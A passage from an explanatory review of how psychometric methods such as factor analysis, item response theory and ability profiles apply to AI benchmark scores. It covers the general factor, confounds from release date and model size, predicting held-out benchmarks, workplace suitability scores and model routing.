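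Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives their correlation. With the left-hand pair of factors, the two coding benchmarks correlate 0.49 + 0.25, or 0.74, and a coding benchmark correlates 0.49 − 0.25, or 0.24, with a mathematics benchmark. The right-hand pair gives the same correlations. Statisticians call the step from one pair to the other a rotation, and they often choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. Maimon and colleagues assume that their eight factors are uncorrelated, and most of their tasks load heavily on one factor each, as in the right-hand pair. A general factor could therefore be spread across all eight.

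The number of models also affects how many factors are found, because a small factor can be distinguished from chance among thousands of models but not among dozens. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied parallel analysis to 4,395 models and kept five factors, although the first accounted for 62 per cent of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) likewise reports a first factor that accounts for almost 70 per cent of the variance, and up to three factors larger than random data would produce. Two studies can therefore report different numbers of factors, such as one and five, when the underlying structure is much the same.

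The results also depend on the choice of tests. The ten benchmarks in the 156-model study are mostly hard tests of science, mathematics and coding. *CogBattery* (2026) instead gave 54 models tasks modelled on human cognitive tests, and the first component accounted for only 39 per cent of the variance. Parallel analysis kept two dimensions, or one with a shorter set of scores.

| Analysis | Models | Largest factor | Factors kept | Rule for the number |
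|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 33% | 3 | Balance of fit and simplicity |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% | 2 | Fit of a proposed structure |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | – | 8 | Eigenvalue above 1; 85% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 75% | 1 | Random data |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | 39% | 1 or 2 | Random data |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 62% | 5 | Random data |

### How release date and size inflate the general factor

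If a psychologist pooled the raw scores of children aged 6 to 16, every test would correlate strongly with every other, because older children do better on all of them. Age norms remove this effect from IQ scores, but benchmark tables have no such norms, and they include models that were released years apart and differ in size by a factor of hundreds. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark with results for models from 2019 to 2025 will tend to correlate with any other benchmark that covers a similar period.

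Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured the effect of release date in 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in scores. Release date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark, and after Krakauer subtracted that trend, the first component's share fell to 77 per cent. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually scored above it on the others. Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared, but that result is based on only four models.

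Krakauer's evidence for specialisation beneath the general factor is weaker than it looks. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores sum to nearly zero, as ipsative scores do. Any five scores that sum to zero and have equal variance must correlate −0.25 on average, whatever the models' abilities. Only departures from that average are informative, such as the correlation of +0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 19 models are too few to be sure of them.

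Kearns studied size in the most detail, measuring it by the number of parameters, the values adjusted in training. The scores came from a public leaderboard of freely available models with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The tests were 19 parts of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and included detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. Size alone explained 12 to 52 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the test. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62 to 49 per cent.

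Model size inflates the general factor, but most of the factor remains after adjusting for size. A better measure of scale might remove more of it, since two models with the same number of parameters can have been trained on very different amounts of text. Kearns also did little to exclude near-duplicates, dropping only models with missing scores. Ilić and Gignac had started with an earlier list of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and cut it to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

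Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusory stand-in for size. The argument compares an ordinary factor model with a "structured capabilities model" that makes two changes. It adds size as an influence on every ability, and it replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves, because scores level off near the guessing rate and near 100 per cent. Kearns also tried the curves without the size term. The factors divided the variance that they jointly explained as follows:

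| Model | Largest factor | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, no size term | 72% | 16% | – |
| S-shaped curves, no size term | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| S-shaped curves and size term | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The dominant factor splits into several as soon as the curves are included, and adding size then changes almost nothing, so the split is not evidence that the dominant factor was really size. A general factor could still exist above the new factors, because Kearns allowed them to correlate and the three largest all rise with model size. Adding the size term improved two standard measures that weigh fit against the number of parameters, though the fit itself was slightly worse.

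The three remaining large factors are plausible abilities. The first covers simple counting and reading formulas, the second covers sarcasm and common-sense judgement, and the third covers long chains of steps, such as tracking shuffled objects. Models begin to improve on each factor at a larger size than on the one before. The factors may therefore partly separate tests by difficulty rather than by the kind of thinking they require.

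Kearns then tested whether the abilities predict performance on a test not used to estimate them. For each of the 19 tests, Kearns estimated the abilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models to learn how the abilities relate to the omitted test, and predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for five ordinary principal components and 3.56 for model size alone.

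Benchmark scores clearly contain much information that model size does not. The new abilities' advantage over principal components is doubtful. They did better on 12 of the 19 tests, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one test, on the timing of events, accounts for about 70 per cent of the average gap. A paired comparison of the two methods' errors on each test is not significant either (p ≈ 0.18). Kearns did not try predicting from a single overall score, so the experiment cannot show whether five abilities predict better than one overall score.

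### One ability, or many that improve together

Even if the general factor came entirely from model size, it would help someone choose a model, just as age helps predict which of two children can do long division. The cause matters more for tasks unlike any existing benchmark. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, "deep" and "contingent". If the general factor is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate and developers have to improve each one separately. The abilities then rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the improvements at once.

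Benchmark scores look almost the same in both cases. There are past examples of each. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict the next word, beat specialised systems at one language task after another. Epoch AI counts the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's investment in coding and computer use did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this reading, though such training might improve performance on other tasks too.

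Human g has the same ambiguity. Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. Sampling theory and mutualism explain psychometric g without assuming psychological g. Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can experiment on copies of the same subject. A developer could train one copy of a model further on coding alone and leave another unchanged. If the first copy also became better at chemistry and contract law, that would support the deep reading. Outsiders could use a weaker test suggested by Epoch AI, which is to give models unusual tasks and check whether the general factor still predicts their scores. But outsiders don't know what data a company trained its models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for those models.

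### A weakness that every model shares

Factor analysis cannot detect a strength or weakness that all the models have in common. Take three models that are all much better at algebra than at counting objects in a picture:

| | Algebra | Counting | Algebra, standardised | Counting, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95 | 35 | +1 | +1 |
| Model 2 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 85 | 25 | −1 | −1 |

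Standardising subtracts each benchmark's average, which removes the 60-point gap between algebra and counting and leaves three flat profiles. The two benchmarks correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis would find only one general factor. Adding a person who scores 60 on algebra and 100 on counting lowers the correlation across the four rows from 1 to −0.93.

IQ tests also miss strengths and weaknesses that people share. Nearly everyone is better at recognising faces than at multiplying eight-digit numbers in their head, but a battery normed on people would give the average person 100 on both. The long dispute about human profiles concerns differences between people, so its results are not evidence about shared patterns like this one.

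Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology. On average, the models did better with text than with pictures on all three. In the matrix test, which asks for the missing piece of a pattern, GPT-5 solved 54 to 61 per cent of the text puzzles and 28 per cent of the picture puzzles. People solved about 44 per cent of the text puzzles and, in an earlier study, 81 per cent of the picture puzzles. The text and picture puzzles were different questions, so the direction of each gap matters more than its size. On the other two tests, people largely agreed with one another about which versions were hard. Agreement with people was similarly high for only two of the ten models, and close to zero or negative for the other eight. However, only 11 people took those two tests.

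### Adding people to the scale

A September 2026 extension of Epoch's index adds nine levels of human performance, from the average person to committees of experts, to the table of model scores. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzle benchmarks such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single score per test-taker cannot fit this pattern, because it would rank people either above those models on both kinds of benchmark or below them on both.

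The extension therefore gives every person and model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and gives every benchmark a positive weight for each:

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − difficulty)

The floor is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question, and S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the terms are added, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

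The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most. At the end of August 2026, the best models scored above every human level on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were about level with a skilled generalist on agentic work, which covers long tasks such as software projects. They were probably above the average person but below the experts on fluid intelligence, which the visual puzzles define. People also led on the fourth axis, older question-answering tests, but only because nobody had run the latest models on the tests that best define it.

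These positions depend heavily on assumptions, because only 6 per cent of the cells in the table contain a score. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. They produced the same set only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and built in an expectation that each new model in a family would improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs gave different positions to the human levels, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. When the researchers used three axes instead of four, the results again differed between runs.

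The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did. But that comparison included people and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single scale cannot fit, so it does not show how much the four abilities help distinguish models from each other.

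## Predicting an AI model's unseen results

The case for human profiles depends on whether they predict an outcome better than the overall score does. Tables of AI results rarely include an outside outcome such as a supervisor's rating, but a benchmark can serve as the outcome instead. An analyst hides one benchmark, predicts each model's score on it from the model's average on the others, then predicts it again from several factors. The increase in explained variance is the closest AI counterpart of incremental validity.

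If two models have the same average score but one is better at coding, only the factors can predict that the better coder will do better on a hidden coding benchmark.

The analyst has to hide some of the models too, because extra predictors always seem to help when a regression is tested on the same models used to estimate its weights. To do this, the analyst sets aside a fifth of the models, estimates the weights from the rest, predicts the scores of those set aside, and repeats the process until every model has been set aside once. Irrelevant predictors then tend to make the predictions worse.

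The hidden benchmark is the same general kind of test as the benchmarks used to predict it, so predicting a model's score on it is closer to predicting one subtest from the others than to predicting how someone will do at work. The analyst also needs other models' scores on the hidden benchmark to estimate the weights. The method can therefore predict how a new model will do on an existing benchmark, but not on one that nobody has run.

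### Hiding one economic benchmark at a time

Kearns predicted omitted tests from five abilities but did not compare those predictions with ones from a single overall score. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made that comparison using results Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering.

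Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. In τ²-Bench, they use software tools to help simulated customers, and in τ³-Banking, they carry out banking requests within a bank's rules. The other eight cover science and general knowledge, difficult programming, reading long documents and following instructions.

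Scores on the twelve benchmarks correlate 0.79 on average, and the first principal component accounts for 79 per cent of the variance. Parallel analysis, which compares the data with random tables, supported keeping only that component, so the economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor. Zhu still extracted three factors, as an exploratory step, to see whether they would help with prediction.

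Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. Averaged over the four, the results were:

| Predictors | Variance explained on the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 45.9% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77.1% |
| Three factors | 80.8% |
| Three factors plus other facts about the model | 80.0% |

The three factors add 3.7 percentage points to what the average explains, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.5. This reduces the typical error by about 9 per cent. The gain was 3.8 points when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89 models. There was a gain on all four economic benchmarks, though the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

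This is smaller than the median of 6 per cent in the Woodcock-Johnson school regressions, but the benchmark average leaves less to explain than IQ does. The three factors account for 16 per cent of what the average missed, while the children's cluster scores account for roughly 12 per cent of what IQ missed. Relative to the room for improvement, shape therefore improves prediction about as much for these models as it did for schoolchildren.

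Three factors predict better than an average even though the data support only one factor. In a table of this size, parallel analysis keeps a second component only if it captures more than 13 per cent of the variance, and this one captured 7.6 per cent. A component that is too small to distinguish from chance by that rule can still carry some information about a hidden score. The gain over the average was 2.1 points with two factors and 5.9 with five. Counting factors is therefore a poor way to test whether shape predicts anything.

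The gain also extends beyond economic benchmarks. When Zhu hid the other eight, the three factors predicted seven of them better than the average did, and the mean gain was 4.8 points.

### How far to trust the gain

Each time Zhu hid one of the four economic benchmarks, the other three stayed among the predictors. Scores on Terminal-Bench Hard, another set of command-line tasks, remained when Terminal-Bench v2.1 was the target, and scores on τ²-Bench remained when τ³-Banking was. A regression on three factors can improve on the average simply by giving more weight to benchmarks that closely resemble the target, much as a vocabulary subtest predicts a vocabulary-heavy school test. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, but did not run it. The gain would probably be smaller for a buyer whose task resembles none of the published benchmarks.

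The result also depends on the statistical method. The figures above come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted scores and keeps the weights small. Another linear method gave nearly the same gain. But Zhu also tried two decision-tree methods, which group the models by a series of yes-or-no questions about their scores. With these, the three factors predicted worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, and explained variance fell by 23 and 18 points. Zhu had fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data but had not specified which method would be used to test this one.

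The reversal may come more from how Zhu calculated the factor scores than from the models' abilities. The three factors correlate strongly, and the scores seem to retain mainly what distinguishes each factor from the other two. The first factor alone explained 11 per cent of the variance on the hidden benchmarks, while the plain average explained 77 per cent. To recover a model's general level, a method has to add the three scores together. A regression does that directly, while a decision tree has to approximate the sum with many splits, and here it had fewer than 80 models to train on at a time. The tree methods also predicted slightly worse than ridge regression when they used only the average.

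Release date matters more for anyone using these figures, because it explains about half the variance in the first factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The confidence interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so its size is very uncertain.

Some of the average's success therefore comes from separating old models from new ones, but a buyer usually chooses among models on sale at the same time. Suppose that release date and size account for 45.9 per cent of the variance in a hidden benchmark, as in the table, and that the average captures all of it. Among models of the same date and size, the average would then explain 58 per cent of the remaining variance, and the three factors would explain another 7 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because Zhu did not repeat the prediction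 test on date-adjusted scores. Comparing only similar models restricts the range of scores, as happened with the gifted adolescents.

### Whether commonsense scores predict anything specific

Developers often treat a benchmark as a measure of one skill. Gevers and Daelemans tested this assumption for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026). They ran 23 freely available models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and revised versions of each. They also gave the models eight other tasks that should need common sense, such as recognising that a character holds a false belief, detecting sarcasm, understanding an indirect request and spotting physically impossible events in a story.

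Some of the simple correlations were high. WinoGrande, a benchmark in which models work out what an ambiguous word refers to, correlated at 0.88 with the false-belief task. To see whether general ability explained these correlations, Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on three benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and science. With these controls, no correlation remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

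This null result is weak evidence, because 23 models are very few for so many controls. A correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach significance, even if it were the only one tested.

In their other, more practical analysis, they estimated the weights from five families and predicted the scores of models in the sixth, first from size and the three control benchmarks, and then with commonsense scores added. On the false-belief task, explained variance rose from −28 to 48 per cent. (A negative figure means that the predictions were worse than giving every model the average score.) On the task about impossible events, it rose from 4 to 45 per cent. The commonsense scores also improved predictions for presupposition, the unstated assumptions behind a sentence. For sarcasm and recognising emotions in conversation, every version predicted worse than the average score would have.

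The two largest gains are more than ten times Zhu's, mainly because the baseline was so poor. The controls are a weak substitute for an overall score because they covered a few grammatical rules, three topics in advanced mathematics and logic, and graduate-level science questions that the smallest models could probably only guess at. The commonsense benchmarks may have helped because they measure these models' general ability better, rather than because they measure common sense. A similar problem inflated the gains in Nye and colleagues' meta-analysis of job performance.

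A further check supports this reading. If the benchmarks measured separate skills, those about social situations should best predict social tasks, and those about physical objects should best predict physical tasks. But across all pairs of benchmarks and tasks, correlations were weaker within a domain than between domains. To isolate the effect of shape, Gevers and Daelemans would have had to enter the average of all their benchmarks first and then add the individual scores.

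### How many questions it takes to measure a profile

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* compares one ability with several more directly, using 65 models that all answered the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. It relies on item response theory, which estimates models' abilities and questions' difficulties on the same scale. With one ability, the formula is

chance of a correct answer = S(a × (ability − difficulty))

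Here S is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's formula, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The version with several abilities replaces the single ability with a general ability plus a sum of narrower ones, weighted differently for each question.

The researchers used results from 55 models to estimate the properties of every question. They then gave each of the other ten models a few questions from 16 tasks, estimated its abilities from the answers, and predicted its average score on 112 tasks it had not attempted. They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the models. The version that estimated several abilities had an average error below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 points after 128.

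The advantage of using several abilities rather than one depended on the number of questions. When the researchers chose the questions in advance, predictions from one ability were about as accurate as predictions from several until they used more than 32 questions. When they chose each question based on the model's earlier answers, accuracy was again similar after 16 questions. Using several abilities worked better on a mathematics benchmark, while using one worked better on a reading benchmark. After 128 questions, using several abilities gave smaller errors on every task.

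This is expected, given the reliability of difference scores. A handful of answers is enough to estimate roughly how good a model is, because every question carries some information about its general ability, but it isn't enough to tell reliably whether the model is better at mathematics than at reading, because only some of the questions test each. Profiles are easier to measure reliably in AI models than in children, because a developer can ask a model thousands of questions without tiring it.

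Shape also mattered less when the researchers used some questions from a benchmark to predict results on the rest of it. After 128 questions, the average error was 3.41 points with one ability and 3.38 with several.

These results are limited because the main analysis left out models that reason step by step, apart from a small check on one of them. The 112 tasks were also new only to the ten models. The other 55 had already answered the questions, and their answers determined the questions' difficulties.

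### Predicting success on a single question

Someone with a new task usually has no other models' answers to it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by describing the question itself, using 18 scales they wrote for how much a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five cover kinds of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person to answer.

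Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. For a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those five people had reached by consensus, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues call the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

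They then gave all the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. They estimated it only from questions on which no other demand was higher, so that failures were more likely to come from a lack of that ability. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. A model's 18 abilities make up its profile.

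Such a profile doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, unlike a factor score or an IQ. It can therefore reveal a weakness that every model shares, which factor analysis hides. The profiles also differed in sensible ways, with larger models having more knowledge and models that reason step by step doing better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information.

Zhou and colleagues show how a profile could predict success, using the example of a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question whose demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability of 2.25 exceeds the question's average demand of 1.25, so comparing averages favours success. But the question demands level 4 of an ability on which the model reaches only 2, so the profile predicts failure. A second model with abilities of 1, 4, 2 and 2 has the same average but would have about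 an even chance of success. If falling short on one ability is enough to cause failure, the profile's shape could matter more than a weighted sum of scores would suggest.

#### How well the ratings predict

Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions without these profiles. They trained a separate random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. Each forest took a question's 18 demand ratings and how hard the answer was to guess, and estimated the chance that the model would answer correctly. They compared this method with a forest that used a numerical summary of the words in the question, and with a small language model trained on the full text.

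The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
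| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Predictions from the demand ratings were no more accurate than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy on new ones. On new benchmarks, the chances of success they gave were also closer to the actual success rates, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

Predictions with an AUC of 0.75 on an entirely new benchmark are useful but far from reliable. For o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the AUC was 0.71. The battery has few very hard questions, and o1 already answered 84 per cent of the battery correctly. The much stronger models of late 2026 would probably fail too few questions to learn from unless researchers added harder ones.

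Later work has extended the scales more than it has tested the profiles. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used school surveys and other human test results to tie each level to the share of the world's population that could succeed at it. They report that current AI ranks higher relative to people on knowledge than on other abilities. They checked the new scales against human success rates, so the results do not show whether profiles predict what AI models can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the demand ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the approach to jobs.

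### The missing comparison with one overall ability

ADeLe does not test a baseline that uses a single overall ability for each model, either in its main results or among the alternative predictors in its appendix. The high AUCs therefore show that the ratings capture what makes questions hard, but not that the shape of a model's profile matters. A forest trained on one model's answers could learn that model's particular weaknesses, such as mathematics. But it would predict just as well if the same questions were hard for all 15 models and the models differed only in how many they could answer.

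Several additional results fit that simpler account. For example, a random forest that used only how unusual the question was, how long it would take and how hard its answer was to guess had an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. Much of what makes success predictable is therefore unrelated to any particular kind of ability.

Zhou and colleagues also trained one forest on all 15 models together, with a label for each model. Its AUCs of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74 were almost the same as those of the separate forests, which could mean that the models have similar patterns of difficulty. But the forest could still learn a different pattern for each label, so it is not a one-ability baseline either.

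One alternative predictor did use the profiles directly. It compared each of a model's 18 abilities with the matching demand, turned each difference into a chance of success and averaged the results. Its best AUC was 0.76, with no training beyond estimating the abilities. Zhou and colleagues did not replace each model's profile with a flat one at the same average level, which would have shown how much of that accuracy came from the profile's shape.

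A suitable baseline already exists in psychometrics, and Zhou and colleagues describe it in their review of earlier work. The linear logistic test model gives each test-taker one ability and calculates a question's difficulty from its demands:

chance of success = S(ability − (w₁ × demand₁ + w₂ × demand₂ + …))

The weights w are the same for every model. A researcher could fit this version to the 16,108 questions, then fit a second version whose weights differ between models, and compare their predictions on benchmarks that weren't used to fit either one. If mathematics lowers one model's chances of answering correctly more than another's, the second version should predict better, and the difference would measure how much the profile's shape adds to the prediction.

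## Choosing AI models for particular tasks

An army has to divide its recruits among jobs because a recruit who trains as a mechanic cannot also serve as a radio operator. A company, however, can run as many copies of one AI model as it is willing to pay for. In the earlier example of two workers and two jobs, A was better than B at both, but the best arrangement still gave B one of them. If A were an AI model, the employer would use A for both jobs and get 22 points instead of 21. The employer would use B only if it were cheaper than A or better at one of the jobs.

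A profile can therefore help a buyer only on tasks where some other model beats the one with the highest overall score, on quality or on price. It can help more when the models' average scores are closer. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of five points. If their averages are equal, using the better model for each task beats using either one for every task by 2.0 points on average. If one model leads by five points on average, the gain over using only that model falls to 0.4 points, and if it leads by ten, to 0.04. Even these gains assume that the buyer always knows which model will do better on each task.

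### Matching models to kinds of work

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026), Jonathan Prunty and colleagues estimated ability profiles for six AI systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI. They assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, following the ADeLe method. They dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the rest into eight, because many questions demanded the same abilities together.

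All six profiles had much the same shape and differed mainly in level. The systems were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning actions, reasoning about causes and tools, and keeping track of objects out of sight. On a scale where one unit matches one level of demand, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.7, Gemini 3 Flash 3.4 and the other four between 2.6 and 2.9. The clearest departure from the common shape was in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-highest system scored 2.37.

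To find out which abilities work requires, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of job, from warehouse work to data analysis. Each employee chose the five most important of 18 activities, such as problem solving or building rapport. For each chosen activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities the robot would need most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and learned procedures got the most points for nearly every activity.

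A system's suitability for an activity is an average of its abilities, weighted by those points. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash second. The order of the other four varied, mostly on social activities. For example, GPT-4o mini led those four in building rapport.

Someone choosing among these six systems would therefore learn almost nothing from their profiles beyond their overall level. But the six ranged from small, cheap models to a flagship, which made them easy to tell apart by level alone. Such large differences in level can hide differences in shape that would matter when choosing between two flagships.

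The shared shape matters more when the alternative is a person, who may be good at the things all six systems do badly. However, Prunty and colleagues did not profile any people, so a company cannot use their scores to decide which tasks to leave to its staff. The weaknesses also depend on the rating scales, because a level-3 demand for tracking objects may be harder than a level-3 demand for knowledge. The researchers do not assume that the two are equivalent. The raw results differ less than the profiles suggest. On average, the systems correctly answered 46 per cent of the questions that involved tracking objects and 59 per cent of those that needed factual knowledge. Nearly all the questions needed factual knowledge.

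The researchers did not check the suitability scores against real work. They tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set themselves, and the estimated shapes correlated 0.92 with the true ones. They generated the simulated answers using the method's own assumptions, so this result shows only that the calculation works if those assumptions are right. The employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work requires. A high score therefore means that a system suits an activity better than other systems do, but the system may still be unable to do it.

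An average can mislead a company that is deciding whether to hand a task from a person to a model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but 80 per cent of the bridge's length is made up of the long, weak spans, so the span under a person crossing it averages 6.8 metres. Similarly, users run into a model's large gaps more often than those gaps' share of the total count. The argument is theoretical and applies to averages taken over gaps. A benchmark that sampled tasks in the proportions in which a company meets them would give the right average, but the company still wouldn't know which tasks the model was likely to fail.

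### When the weakest ability sets the limit

Any suitability score has to assume something about how abilities combine. In a compensatory task, strengths can make up for weaknesses, as when a translator with a large vocabulary gets by with shaky grammar. In a task with a bottleneck, the weakest necessary ability limits the result. A travel assistant that plans well and writes politely but misreads dates will still book the wrong flight. The formula that Prunty and colleagues use covers both cases:

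suitability = (w₁θ₁ᵖ + w₂θ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

Each θ is an ability, the weights w add up to 1, and p sets how much strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. Low abilities count for more as p falls. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which the researchers used for their main results. At minus infinity, only the lowest ability counts.

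Take one model with abilities of 5, 5 and 1 and another with 4, 4 and 3. If the abilities have equal weights, the two models compare like this:

| Rule | Abilities 5, 5, 1 | Abilities 4, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths count extra (p = 2) | 4.12 | 3.70 |
| Strengths fully offset weaknesses (p = 1) | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Strengths partly offset weaknesses (p = 0) | 2.92 | 3.63 |
| The weakest ability sets the limit | 1 | 3 |

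Two models with the same average ability can have very different chances of success on a single task. Suppose a task requires three abilities, each at level 2. The first model exceeds the required level by 3 on two abilities but falls short by 1 on the third. The second exceeds it by 2 on two abilities and by 1 on the third. If success depends on the average margin, the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve gives both models an 84 per cent chance. If it depends only on the smallest margin, the first model has a 27 per cent chance and the second 73 per cent.

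Bottlenecks would therefore make shape matter even when every ability has the same weight, but there is little evidence about how common they are. To estimate the profiles, Prunty and colleagues chose a rule between the two extremes because it worked well on their simulated systems, and they left the question of which rule fits real tasks to later work. The choice hardly mattered in their own comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities when they varied p, because a model that leads on nearly every ability will win under almost any rule.

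### Sending each question to a different model

A router is a program that sends each question to the model it predicts will do best. Routing is the most direct practical test of whether differences between models are useful, because researchers can count how many more questions a router gets right than the best single model. They usually also calculate the score of a perfect router, which uses hindsight to pick a model that answered correctly, if any did.

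Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested routers on 13 flagship models of 2025 and, separately, on 20 small ones. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, used eight small models and four benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, used 14 models on sale in August 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives gains over the best single model, in percentage points:

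| Study | Perfect router | Best real method |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, flagship models | 19.7 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues, small models | 23.6 | 3.9 |
| Shihab and colleagues, range over four benchmarks | 9.7 to 30.7 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Lee | 9.9 | 5.8 |

Real routers captured only a small part of the gain possible with a perfect router, and some captured none. Several that Li and colleagues tested did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. In the study by Shihab and colleagues, the confidence interval for the best router's gain on each benchmark included zero.

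#### Why a perfect router looks so good

Part of the perfect router's advantage is luck. If ten identical copies of a model each have an independent 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, a perfect router would score 99.9 per cent, even though no copy is better than another. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, found a similar effect in five versions of one image-and-text model that differed only in the random seed used in training. They estimate that redistributing successes by chance would produce an advantage of 0.096, out of the apparent 0.113.

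Running each model many times removes most of this luck. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and corrected for lucky draws. A perfect router would still have raised the average score from 82.4 to 88.8 per cent. The lower figure is a demanding baseline because it already uses the best model for each benchmark. The paper's headline figure, an 82 per cent improvement, is much less useful because it depends on a free and infallible judge picking the best of many answers. Most of the researchers work for Martian, a company that sells routing.

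Different models therefore succeed on different questions more than chance would explain, but routers can seldom predict which model will succeed. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five best methods were within 0.22 points of one another on average, and the best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. The routers had mostly learned which models were strong overall. They kept sending hard questions to those models, although the models that could answer these questions were spread more evenly across the pool. Increasing the training data from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, together with a larger text encoder and further training, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points.

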